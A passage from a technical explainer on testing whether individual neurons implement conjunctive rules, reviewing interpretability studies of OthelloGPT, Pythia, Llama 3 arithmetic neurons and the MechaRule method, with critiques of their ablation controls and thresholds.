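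The two accounts lead to different readings of a small ablation effect. Suppose a neuron adds 1.0 to the margin, but ablating it lowers the margin by only 0.3. If counterweights that respond to the neuron were already subtracting 0.7, ablation removes both contributions, so 0.3 is the neuron's net effect in the intact model and 1.0 is its effect before the counterweights offset it. If instead a dormant backup adds 0.7 after the ablation, the intact model was getting the full 1.0 from the neuron. In either case, the tester can measure the 1.0 by ablating the neuron while holding all later components at their activations from the intact run. Reporting both numbers is better than choosing one.

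### Redundant neurons and irrelevant ones

Ablating a neuron can have little effect either because the neuron is redundant, meaning other components can take over its function, or because it is irrelevant to the task. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on single components of the intact model can't always distinguish these cases. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, the same influence on the output and the same ablation effect of zero. They differ only after the main component is removed.

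The tester therefore has to ablate neurons together. With invented loss increases on inputs where both conditions hold:

| Ablated neurons | Two redundant neurons | Two irrelevant neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The first alone | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The second alone | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.04 |

For the redundant pair, the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones by 0.36. For the irrelevant pair, the excess is zero.

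Redundancy can produce this pattern even if no component responds to the ablation. Suppose a later layer predicts "block" whenever the sum of two neurons' activations exceeds 1, and both activate at 2 on "cell" in prison passages. Removing either one leaves a sum of 2, so the prediction stays the same. Switching on either one in a biology passage is enough to produce "block". Khemais describes the general case, in which patching any single component changes the decision but ablating a single component never does. A neuron that passes the reverse test and seems dispensable under ablation is therefore a good candidate for redundancy.

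Testing every pair of neurons would take too long. Gong and colleagues remove the main components once, then measure how much this increases the ablation effect of each remaining one. On the name-completion circuit, this method had a 94% chance of ranking a known backup head above another head, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. As a control, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and removed the 16 that best matched the main components in damage and depth. The figure fell to about 40%, so damage alone doesn't explain the result.

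For a conjunctive neuron, the first substitutes to try are neurons with similar means in the four cases, including those in other layers. If ablating them all together has no effect on the predicted output, and switching them on also has no effect, irrelevance becomes the more likely explanation. This search could miss a substitute with a different response pattern, so the tester should also rank the remaining neurons the way Gong and colleagues rank heads.

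## Tests in a board-game model whose rules are known

OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, is well suited to tests for conjunctions because the game's rules are themselves conjunctions and a short program can replay any game and label every square exactly. Whether a square is empty is not open to disagreement, as whether a passage is "about prisons" can be. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 looked for neurons in OthelloGPT that follow conjunctive rules, and their conclusions differ on how much of the model's computation these neurons perform.

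### The game and the model

Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal if the square is empty and an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs leads from it to one of the player's own. The player then flips the discs on that line to their own colour.

OthelloGPT receives only the list of moves, not the board, and predicts the next move. It has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 2,048 neurons in each. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it could learn the rules from them but not strategy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that its predicted move is legal in 99.94% of positions. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves is larger than the 0.06% error rate this implies, and grows during a game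 to about 7% near the end.

The model works out the board internally to predict legal moves. Nanda (2023) showed in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a linear classifier can read each square's state from the vectors that pass between layers. The classifier works well only if squares are labelled "mine", "theirs" or empty, relative to the player about to move. In several trial cases, changing a vector along one of the classifier's directions changed which moves the model predicted, so the model uses this representation.

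Researchers name the neurons by layer and number, and the squares by row (A to H) and column (0 to 7). Nanda found that neuron L5N1393 seems to represent "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine". These three squares lie on a diagonal, and the pattern makes C0 a legal move. But C0 can also be legal because of a longer diagonal, a row or a column. Each playable square has 15 to 18 such patterns, so the full rule for one move is an OR of ANDs. A neuron could usefully detect one of the patterns or several.

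Near misses are much more common here than in the example of "cell" and prisons. If each of the three conditions held independently in a third of all positions, all three would hold in 1 position in 27 and exactly two would hold in 6 in 27, so ordinary games would contain six near misses for every positive. In real games the squares are not independent, because a disc can only be placed next to other discs, so a tester should still count how often each case occurs.

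### A neuron with three conditions

In 2024 a team in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, proposed that OthelloGPT computes the board with many separate rules of thumb. Their best-documented example is the neuron L1N421. When A4 is the latest move and the two squares below it, B4 and C4, are occupied, it shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is usually right, because the opponent has just played A4 and may have flipped the discs below it.

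The team's case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, checks the rule in 50 games, at the point in each where A4 is played:

| Squares below A4 after the move | Games | L1N421 |
|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 both "theirs" | 37 | Active, correctly |
| B4 or C4 "mine", neither empty | 7 | Active, wrongly |
| B4 or C4 empty | 6 | Silent |

The second row shows that the neuron responds to whether the squares are occupied, not to whose discs are on them, so it does not detect the real condition for flipping the column. Its signal is right about both squares in 37 of the 44 games in which it activates. In the other seven, later layers correct the mistake, in most cases by layer 3 or 4.

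The last row contains six near misses for the proposed rule, and the neuron behaves as the rule predicts in all of them. But B4 is the empty square in five of these games and C4 in only one, so the evidence that C4 matters comes from a single position. The comparison also can't test whether A4 must be the latest move, because it is the latest move in every row. A full test would add positions in which B4 and C4 are occupied but the latest move was not A4.

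The case study also traces how the neuron "knows" that B4 is occupied. Another neuron, L0N377, activates when A4 is played while B4 is still empty, and it inhibits L1N421. If B4 has already been played, three attention heads carry a strong negative signal from that earlier move, which keeps L0N377 silent. The condition "B4 is occupied" therefore reaches L1N421 as the absence of an inhibiting signal. In two of the games, the contributions to L1N421's pre-activation, leaving out its bias, were:

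| Source | Game 0 (B4 occupied) | Game 11 (B4 empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Attention in layer 0 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Neurons in layer 0 | 1.12 | −0.58 |
| Attention in layer 1 | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| Total | 3.54 | 0.48 |

The total is about 3.1 lower in game 11. Layer 0's neurons, including L0N377, account for 1.7 of this and its attention for 1.3, so inhibition by L0N377 is an important part of the mechanism but probably not all of it. The two games also differ in many other ways, because one position comes from move 5 and the other from move 28. A matched pair would give a cleaner comparison.

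L0N377 itself appears to detect a conjunction, "A4 is the latest move AND B4 is empty". L1N421 therefore does not combine all of its conditions itself, since at least part of the interaction between A4 and B4 is already present in its pre-activation.

The evidence that the network uses L1N421 comes from its output weights, which point along the "theirs" directions for the three squares, not from ablation. In the position where the team found the neuron, the model's representation of C4 changed from uncertain to correctly "theirs". L1N421 contributed about 37% of that change, and about 60% of its activation came from the signal that A4 had been played, so the traced rule explains 20–25% of the change. Two other neurons contributed a further 30%.

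### Neurons that detect sets of patterns

The MATS team then looked for neurons that detect the patterns that make a move legal. They counted a neuron as active when its activation exceeded a threshold, and tested whether it was active whenever at least one of a set of patterns was on the board and almost never otherwise. All the patterns in a set had to make the same move legal. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons had an F1 score above 0.99.

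An F1 score above 0.99 is a demanding standard, because misses and false alarms together can amount to only about 2% of the correct detections. Near misses are common in Othello, so a neuron that often responded when only two of three conditions held could not score this high. The main weakness is the threshold, which can make a neuron that adds up the conditions look like an AND. A neuron can therefore score well even if its activation on near misses is well above the baseline.

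These neurons typically detect a group of patterns, so their rule is an OR of ANDs rather than a single conjunction. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect patterns for a single move covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns on the board with an F1 above 0.99. Coverage rose to 90.6% with an F1 threshold of 0.9 and no restriction to single moves.

To test whether the model uses these neurons, the team ablated each one in games that contained one of its patterns. In layers 3 to 6, the probability of the move that the patterns permit fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points, while the probability of every other move rose by an average of 0.03 points. The rise adds almost no evidence, because probabilities must sum to 1 and a fall of 1.5 points spread over about 60 other outputs gives a mean rise of 0.025 points, whichever neuron the team ablates. The fall is more useful. If there are ten legal moves,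 each should get a probability of about 10%, so 1.5 points is roughly a seventh of the move's probability. That is a noticeable effect for one neuron, but judging how unusual it is would require a comparison with equally active control neurons.

In layer 7, the last layer, ablating a pattern neuron instead raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 points. These neurons detect that a move is legal and lower its logit. The team suggests that the neurons even out the probabilities, because a model trained on random games does best if it gives every legal move the same probability. Two neurons can therefore respond to the same OR of ANDs and have opposite effects on the output.

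### Decision trees for every neuron

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search. For each neuron, they fitted a regression tree that predicts its activation from 320 true-or-false conditions: whether each of the 64 squares is mine, theirs or empty, whether it was the latest move, and whether the latest move flipped it. Each tree could check at most four conditions before making a prediction. They trained the trees on data from 6,000 games.

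Singh and colleagues turn a tree into an OR of ANDs by sorting its end points into "on" and "off" and keeping the paths to the "on" ones. They also simplify the result, so that a path requiring E2 to be neither "theirs" nor empty becomes "E2 is mine". Their tool lists the neurons whose rules a given pattern satisfies.

In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. They outperformed two simpler methods, lasso regression and RIPPER. Lasso regression predicts the activation as a weighted sum of a few conditions. RIPPER, a rule learner of the kind described earlier, predicts only whether the neuron is on or off.

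The advantage over lasso suggests that the activations are not simple sums, but the comparison does not isolate conjunctions, because the lasso formula leaves out the nonlinear function that turns a weighted sum into an AND gate. A fairer baseline would apply GELU to the weighted sum before comparing it with the activation. Fitting the regression with an interaction term before and after the nonlinearity would also show whether the neuron computes the interaction or it is already present in the neuron's input.

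Singh and colleagues also compared each neuron's input weights with the directions that represent the board, and picked out the conditions with unusually large weights. The trees' most important conditions matched these better than the most important conditions from lasso or RIPPER did. This is evidence that the neurons take the trees' conditions as inputs, but it doesn't establish how the neurons combine them.

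Four checks are too few for many of the rules that the MATS team found. For example, a neuron might detect two patterns for C0, one along the diagonal (D1 theirs, E2 mine) and one along the row (C1 theirs, C2 mine). If D1 is theirs but E2 is not mine, a tree that has checked C0, D1 and E2 still has to check both C1 and C2, which makes five checks. No other order always finishes in four. A depth-4 tree can therefore only approximate an OR of two three-square patterns. Singh and colleagues mention that a conjunction of five conditions may be out of reach. Some of the 1,135 neurons below the cut-off may follow rules that are too long for the trees.

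Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, offers superposition as another explanation. Zhang trained a model on a 6×6 board and replaced its MLP layers with transcoders, which compute nearly the same output from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Trees predicted many of these features almost perfectly, and Zhang concludes that polysemantic neurons had limited the earlier scores.

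The results only partly support this. The share of features with an F1 above 0.99 fell from 58.1% in the first layer to 1.8% in the last, so the sparse features did not make the late layers easy to describe. F1 and R² are also different measures, and Zhang's trees could be up to ten checks deep. In the second-to-last layer, 74% of the features Zhang counted as interpretable needed trees of depth 5 to 10, which suggests the depth limit matters as well.

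### Do the trees describe what the network uses?

Singh and colleagues took the neurons whose trees had an R² above 0.7 and replaced their activations with the trees' outputs, across several whole layers at a time. The model still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. When they instead removed the neurons or set them to their mean activations, accuracy fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The replacement test is stronger evidence than ablation alone because it shows that the trees preserve most of what later layers use from these neurons. If the neurons mattered mainly because of the variation the trees miss, which can be up to 30%, replacing them would also have lowered accuracy sharply.

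In their second experiment, they chose two three-square patterns for each of the 60 playable squares, one diagonal and one along a row or column, that make a move there legal. They randomly assigned one as the target and the other as the control. They then set to zero every neuron whose rule matched the target pattern, in positions with only the target pattern and in positions with only the control. The move is legal in both kinds of position, so the control keeps the output the same while changing which pattern makes the move legal.

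| Effect on the legal move | Target, 60 squares | Control, 60 squares | Target, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean fall in logit | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Mean fall in probability (points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The last two columns leave out the 12 squares around the centre, where the results were weaker. Singh and colleagues excluded these squares after seeing those results, so the figures for all 60 squares are the fairer summary.

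The effect in the 48 squares is twice or ten times as large for the target as for the control, depending on the measure. The tenfold difference comes from the strictest measure, which counts only moves that lose more than 99% of their probability. Over 92% of moves did not lose that much. The twofold difference in mean probability understates how specific the effect is, because a probability can't fall below zero. For example, if a move starts at 10%, lowering its logit by 1.85 leaves 1.7%, and lowering it by 0.68 leaves 5.3%. The changes in the logit differ by a factor of 2.7, but the falls in probability, 8.3 and 4.7 points, differ by a factor of less than two. The change in the logit is probably the best single summary.

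The control effect is unsurprising if the neurons detect an OR of ANDs. The experiment selected neurons that respond to the target pattern, whether or not they also respond to the control. Ablating a neuron that detects both patterns should lower the move's probability in both kinds of position. A more direct test of the conjunctions would separate neurons whose rules include both patterns from those whose rules include only the target. Ablating the second group should have little effect in the control positions.

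Since the experiment ablates all the matching neurons together, it also can't establish their individual roles, which can differ. Singh and colleagues looked at the four neurons whose trees best predicted that the latest move had flipped G2. Two wrote "G2 is theirs" to the vector, as expected, while the other two had different functions related to G2.

### A test that kept only the matching neurons

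A bachelor's thesis project written up in 2025 tested the prediction that, if individual neurons implement the rules for flipping discs, the model will still flip the right discs when only those neurons remain.

The project defined each rule by a disc that is already "theirs", a direction, and the number of discs (one to six) flipped before reaching it. L1N1411, one neuron that prompted the idea, seems to detect several of these rules. It activates when the latest move was at F5, G6 or H7 and flips the discs along the diagonal as far as C2. This is another OR of ANDs, with one conjunction for each starting square.

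A neuron counted as matching a rule if its mean activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule held than when it did not. GELU's lowest value is about −0.17, so a difference this large suggested that the neuron's activation was positive when the rule held and negative otherwise. For every move, the project then kept the neurons that matched the rules that applied and set all the others to their mean activations. It measured how well this reproduced the layer's normal changes to which discs the model represents as flipped.

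Keeping the matching neurons and ablating the rest did no better than ablating all neurons, except in later layers, where the test ablated far fewer neurons because so many matched. The author called this mild evidence against the theory that individual neurons follow interpretable rules, but noted that the experiment covered only one family of rules and might contain a bug.

The selection of neurons is the weakest part of the test, because a neuron can show a difference in means and still activate on near misses. Each of the project's rules implies a particular latest move, so a neuron that detects only that move could match every rule that starts from that square, even if its activation doesn't depend on any of the discs to be flipped. The MATS team's 610 neurons had to pass a much stricter test. The negative result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of finding rule neurons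 than against the existence of such neurons.

### Why the results differ

The studies test different stages of the computation. The pattern neurons and most of the neurons with good trees are in the second half of the network, where the model's representation of the board is nearly complete and a neuron can read "D1 is theirs" from a single direction. The flipping experiment concerns how the model works out the board, which is harder because a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to process the whole game, whereas a person would update the board after every move. L1N421 suggests that the early layers do this partly with approximate rules that later layers correct.

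Attention also contributes to this computation, so a theory that describes only the neurons would be incomplete. The thesis project found that many heads copy the colours of discs from earlier moves, and a simplified model of this copying agreed with the real attention output on 82% of occupied squares.

Ablating a set of neurons and keeping only that set also test different claims. Singh and colleagues show that removing the matching neurons does damage, while the thesis project tested whether those neurons are enough by themselves. L1N421 could be a rule detector and still fail the second test, because its rule explains at most a quarter of the one change that the MATS team traced. The thesis project also counted cases in which a layer changed a disc from flipped to not flipped. Neurons that signal flips would not be expected to produce those corrections.

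Redundancy is another reason for small effects. OthelloGPT was trained with dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero and so encourages a network to keep spare copies of important signals. Nanda found signs of redundancy in a pair of games that differed only in move 30, which made C0 legal in one and illegal in the other. None of the neurons whose activations differed most between the games was necessary for the model to predict C0. But copying the activation of L5N1393 alone from the game where C0 was legal into the other game restored 75% of the difference in C0's logit. The 75% may not be typical, because it comes from only one pair of games and the neuron stood out after a search over many neurons.

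The same experiment showed how later neurons can offset an intervention. Two neurons in layer 7 had nearly opposite effects on C0's logit, +2.43 and −2.47, and copying in L5N1393's activation weakened a layer 7 neuron whose effect was strongly negative. The MATS team's average of 1.5 points is therefore a net effect, and it may understate the pattern neurons' contribution before layer 7 responds.

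The studies give good evidence that many neurons in the later layers respond to an OR of ANDs, and that the model uses them as a group. The evidence that single neurons follow exact rules is weaker, even for L5N1393. Nearly all of its high activations occur when the diagonal pattern is on the board, but its activation is also negative in many positions that contain the pattern. The three conditions seem necessary but not sufficient for a strong response, so the neuron may need a fourth condition that nobody has identified. A tester could look for it by fitting a decision tree to the activations in positions where all three conditions hold, then checking the new condition on fresh games.

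## Tests in language models

Text is harder to label than an Othello board, so tests in language models need conditions that are easy to define. Researchers have mostly used pairs of adjacent words, the language of a text, and the two numbers in an arithmetic problem. The studies date from 2023 to 2026 but use models from 2024 or earlier. None applies the full set of tests to any one neuron: near misses for every condition, a fit before and after the nonlinearity, and an ablation with matched controls.

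### Phrases of two words

Gurnee and colleagues (2023) came closest to a four-cell test in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They searched Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that respond to compound words. They chose 21 compounds whose parts mean something different on their own, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For "social security", condition A is that the current word is "security", and condition B is that the previous word is "social". The negative examples met only one condition, as "national security" and "social media" do. Many single neurons distinguished their compound from both kinds of negative example almost perfectly.

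On that evidence alone, each of these neurons would look like an AND gate. But Gurnee and colleagues also ran the neurons on a large sample of ordinary text, where usually neither condition holds, and found that they respond to a great many unrelated phrases. For example, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". On 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Its rule is therefore an OR of many ANDs. Testing near misses could not have revealed this, and a list of top activations would have shown mostly the "Schönhe" words.

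The argument about Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan applies to this neuron too. If it reads the two words separately and responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", it must also respond to at least one of "International factors" and "prime Coven". Ordinary text almost never contains either phrase, so testing this requires invented examples. If the neuron responds to neither, an earlier component must have already combined the words. The first MLP layer in Pythia reads only the current word, so for a neuron in layer 1, attention would have to be that component.

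The weights support the idea that early neurons compute conjunctions. An AND gate needs a negative bias, and in all seven models, neurons in early layers combine large input weights with large negative biases much more than neurons in later layers do. This statistic describes whole layers, though, and is not evidence about any particular phrase.

Gurnee and colleagues also found three neurons in one layer that respond to "social security" but otherwise respond to different phrases. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase in the sample. This works because only one pair of words can occupy a position at a time, so other phrases rarely activate all three neurons together. A later layer could recover the phrase by adding the three activations. Confirming that one does would require an intervention, but the evidence for these neurons comes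 only from activations and weights.

### The word "return" in Go code

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that respond to a kind of text rather than a phrase. They averaged each neuron's activations over a document and tested how well the average predicts the document's language or source. With this test, they found neuron 3108 in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model, which responds to code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but the neuron activates on it only in Go.

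Comparing "return" in Go with "return" in other languages doesn't show that the neuron encodes the conjunction "the word is 'return' AND the code is in Go". The comparison covers only two of the four cases and leaves out other words in Go code. The neuron probably responds to many of those, because the search picked it for its average over whole files. If so, it encodes only "this is Go", and "return" is just a convenient word for showing the difference. Gurnee and colleagues call it a context neuron and suggest that it helps the model tell apart identical words in different languages.

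A neuron's true conditions can also differ slightly from its obvious label. Many of the code neurons don't activate inside comments, so "Go AND not a comment" may describe a Go neuron better than "Go". The French neuron responds to French names in text in other languages. Another neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 above 0.95 on the test set. When Gurnee and colleagues counted its activations on unbalanced text, fewer than half were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the random negative examples to lower the score.

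Researchers did test whether the network uses the context neurons. Setting one neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on text in other languages hardly changed. The effect was 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has about 43 times as many neurons. Two neurons are too few to establish a trend, but anyone testing a large model should expect ablating a single neuron to have a small effect and plan to ablate groups.

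### German phrases that depend on an earlier neuron

A context neuron can also supply one condition of a conjunction that later layers compute. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied neuron L3N669 in the smallest Pythia model, which separates German from English text with an F1 of 0.97. They argue that later neurons complete common German trigrams (sequences of three tokens) only when L3N669 is active. The conjunction would be "the last two tokens begin this trigram AND the text is German", and a tester can switch off the neuron that supplies the second condition.

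Quirke and colleagues switched off L3N669 by setting it to its average activation on English text. This is a good replacement because later layers then receive what they would normally receive in English. The loss rose by over 10% on German text and more than doubled on 189 selected trigrams. They checked each trigram by placing it after 20 random common German tokens, so that the meaning of the passage couldn't help the model.

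They then separated the neuron's direct effect from its indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they ablated the neuron but held every later layer at its activations from the intact run. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron intact but gave the later layers their activations from the ablated run. Both effects were large on German text in general, because L3N669 also directly raises the scores of common German tokens. On the trigrams, the indirect effect accounted for the damage, which indicates that later layers use the neuron's output.

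The selection of the trigrams guaranteed part of that result, because Quirke and colleagues kept only trigrams for which ablation greatly increased the loss and the indirect effect exceeded the direct one. They acknowledge this and make no claim about German phrases in general. The 189 trigrams show that such a dependence exists, but not how common it is.

The experiment also tests only two of the four combinations of conditions, the start of a trigram with and without the German signal. A fuller test would copy L3N669's German activation into English text, with and without the start of the trigram, and check whether the later neurons respond only to the combination. Otherwise, those neurons might be adding evidence from the two sources. It is also unclear whether single later neurons combine the conditions, because Quirke and colleagues remark that the contextual trigrams don't correspond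 to individual neurons. The evidence best supports the claim that one neuron carries the condition "German" and that something in the later layers depends on it.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training, called checkpoints, so Quirke and colleagues could follow how the dependence formed. The model learned the trigrams and a first version of the German neuron at about the same time, around checkpoint 10. For a long stretch of training, the neuron responded reliably to German but contributed little to the network's predictions. L3N669 had an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13, but ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%, compared with over 10% at checkpoint 100.

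At some point in training, 229 neurons distinguished German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85, but ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. Many lost their selectivity within a few checkpoints. A tester who relied on F1 alone would have counted all 229 as German detectors.

It is unclear why the model came to depend on L3N669 to predict the trigrams, since its predictions barely improved as the dependence grew. Quirke and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the extra condition reduces interference. A neuron that continues a German phrase may respond weakly to unrelated text, and requiring the German signal would prevent this.

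### Neurons in arithmetic

Among language-model tasks, arithmetic comes closest to having labels as exact as Othello's. In a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", the two numbers can vary freely, so a grid of all pairs contains every combination of conditions on them, with near misses of every kind. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used such grids to study versions of Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J. In these models, each number up to some limit (1,000 in Llama 3) is a single token.

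The researchers first measured how much each neuron affected the model's answer, before looking at which inputs it responded to. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value on another random problem and ranked the neurons by how much this changed the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the model still produced correct answers when they kept only the top 200 neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of a layer, and held the other neurons in those layers at their average activations. A similar test in the thesis project on OthelloGPT failed, but that project chose its neurons by how well they matched a rule, not by their effect on the output.

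The activations of many of these neurons form simple patterns when plotted over the grid. Some neurons respond when one of the numbers is even or lies in a certain range. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and its output weights raise the scores of those results. Nikankin and colleagues call each pattern a heuristic. They conclude that the model answers by adding up the weak effects of many heuristics instead of following a general procedure.

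The automatic classification compares the problems that activate a neuron most with the problems that fit a given pattern, and counts an overlap above 0.6 as a match. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation implement at least one heuristic. The threshold allows many exceptions, and the method looks only at the strongest activations, so it can't distinguish a conjunction such as "both numbers are even" from the sum of two separate responses. The interaction term would distinguish them, and the grid already contains the data needed to calculate it, but the classification doesn't include that step.

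The grid also gives evidence about where the model combines the numbers. If an ungated neuron, like those in Pythia, read the two numbers separately and responded to results between 150 and 180, it would respond to both 265 − 100 and 365 − 200, which equal 165. By the same argument as for the athletes' names, it would then also have to respond to 265 − 200 or 365 − 100, which equal 65 and 265 and are outside the range. An ungated neuron that responds only within the range must therefore receive a signal that earlier components computed from both numbers. A gated neuron, as in Llama 3, could instead use one reading to test whether the result is at least 150 and the other to test whether it is at most 180. Its activation would then be strongly negative above 180, which a map of only the positive activations would not show.

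Nikankin and colleagues tested the heuristics with two ablations. In the first, they set all the neurons of one heuristic to zero and measured accuracy on 100 problems that fit the heuristic and 100 that don't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on the problems that fit, and by less on the others. They say it didn't fall further because some neurons don't respond to problems that fit their pattern, and because every problem also fits several other heuristics.

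The second ablation took an arithmetic problem and removed the neurons of every heuristic that the problem fits. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that the problem doesn't fit. This is a strong control because the neurons in both groups matter for arithmetic. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer from the fitting heuristics brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage examined.

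The heuristics explain the model's errors less well. Problems that Llama 3 gets wrong fit the patterns of more heuristic neurons, on average, than problems it gets right. The total amount by which these neurons raise the correct answer's score differs slightly between the two groups. So knowing which patterns a problem fits is not enough to predict whether the model will get it right, because the strength of the neurons' responses also matters.

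### Steering the last digit

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, added a test that ablation leaves out by switching a response on where it doesn't belong. They studied addition in Llama 3 and described each result by its digits. For example, the condition "the result ends in 6" is an OR of ten ANDs, one for each pair of last digits that gives a 6, such as 0 and 6 or 9 and 7.

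They selected the 320 neurons with the largest effect on the answer. Setting them all to zero cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while removing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%. Random neurons may be nearly inactive during arithmetic, so this contrast is less informative than Nikankin and colleagues' comparison between two groups of arithmetic neurons.

When Du and colleagues applied the earlier matching method with their digit patterns, it classified only 66 of the 320 neurons, or 21%. This lower share is compatible with the earlier 91% because their list contained no ranges or patterns for single operands, and it shows how much the share of "explained" neurons depends on the list of patterns. They then trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the result from all 320 activations, and it was right over 90% of the time. The activations together therefore contained most of the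 information about the digits, even though few single neurons matched a digit.

To change a final 6 into a 7, for example, they set the 50 most important neurons for 6 to zero and the 50 most important neurons for 7 to their average activation on results ending in 7. The model then produced the intended last digit in 81% of cases, compared with 68% for the tens digit. Changing a digit to a chosen value is a far more specific effect than destroying accuracy, and is good evidence that the group of neurons controls the digit.

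Changing an 8 to a 7 worked 99.9% of the time and changing a 9 to a 0 worked 99.4% of the time, but changing a 9 to a 4 worked only 22% of the time. Digits that are close on a circle running from 0 to 9 and back to 0 were generally easier to exchange. If each neuron followed a sharp rule such as "the result ends in 7", the distance between the digits shouldn't matter. The pattern fits better with graded responses that overlap for neighbouring digits. Du and colleagues suggest a link to earlier evidence that models represent numbers partly in a circular form.

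### Rules for when an ablation matters

In the arithmetic studies described so far, researchers chose a list of patterns by hand. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) presents MechaRule, which learns the rules from ablations. It identifies when removing a unit changes whether the model's answer is correct, rather than when the unit is active.

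The units are coordinates of the vector that an MLP layer outputs, not the layer's neurons. Each coordinate is a weighted sum over all the neurons in the layer and has no nonlinear function of its own, so it can carry a conjunction but can't compute one from separate conditions. Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that there is no general reason for the coordinates of such a vector to be individually meaningful.

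MechaRule finds important units by ablating large groups of them, which means replacing them with average values. If ablating a group changes fewer than 20% of the answers, allowing for sampling error, the method discards the group. Otherwise, it splits the group in half and tests each half, repeating until only single units remain. For each remaining unit, a rule learner then builds a rule that predicts which answers will change when the unit is ablated. The rule is an OR of ANDs of conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3" and "the result is between 175 and 200".

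In the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2, the search needed about 2% of the ablations that testing every unit would take. It found 120 of the 160 units whose removal turns correct answers into wrong ones, including all 48 whose removal changes at least half of the answers. But it found only 11 of the 168 units whose removal turns wrong answers into correct ones. Removing a large group probably replaces one wrong answer with another, so the search discards the group, along with any unit in it that would have corrected the answer if removed alone.

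Sovrano and colleagues score the rules on held-out problems with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance. If an ablation changes 20% of the answers, for instance, a rule that identifies 76% of the changes and is right 76% of the times it predicts one has an MCC of 0.70. The results for arithmetic were:

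| Model | Problems answered correctly | Units found | Units with a rule at MCC 0.70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 71.8% | 135 | 114 |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion parameters | 55.2% | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 2.0% | 310 | 115 |

About half of the arithmetic units, 241 of 485, have a fairly accurate rule. Across all six settings in the study, three of which are not arithmetic, the share is 399 of 1,749, or 23%. The figure for the larger Qwen2 model, 114 of 135 units, may depend on which problems ended up in the test set. When Sovrano and colleagues selected and scored the rules on all the eligible problems, only 41 of the 135 units reached 0.70, even though rules normally score better on data that helped to select them.

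The number of units with any rule also depends on the replacement value. The main experiment used the average for each position in the text. When Sovrano and colleagues instead used an observed activation close to the unit's overall average, the number fell from 135 to 50 in the same model. They also warn that replacing a coordinate may disturb everything that later layers read, because those layers rescale their input.

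A rule can accurately predict which answers change when a unit is ablated even if the unit doesn't detect the rule's conditions. If the ablation lowers the correct answer's score equally on every problem, only answers that narrowly beat an alternative will change. A rule fitted to those changes would then describe the kinds of problem where the model's margin is small, and that description would be wrongly attributed to the unit. To rule this out, a tester could measure the change in the score instead of the change in the answer, and check whether different units get different rules. Fitting a rule to the unit's value on each problem would show whether the unit itself varies with the conditions.

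MechaRule normally begins its search by dividing the problems with a rule for when the model succeeds. As a control, Sovrano and colleagues shuffled the labels used to learn that rule. Across all six settings, the search then found 124 units with an MCC of 0.70 or more, compared with 399 without shuffling, which shows that a sensible division helps to find units. The final rules for the 124 units still predict the real effects of ablation, so this count is not an estimate of false discoveries.

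The counts also don't show how many units depend on a conjunction, since a rule with one condition can score as well as a rule with three. To establish that a unit depends on a conjunction, a tester would have to remove the rule's conditions one at a time and check that each removal makes the prediction worse on new problems.

### The exception neuron in GPT-2 Small

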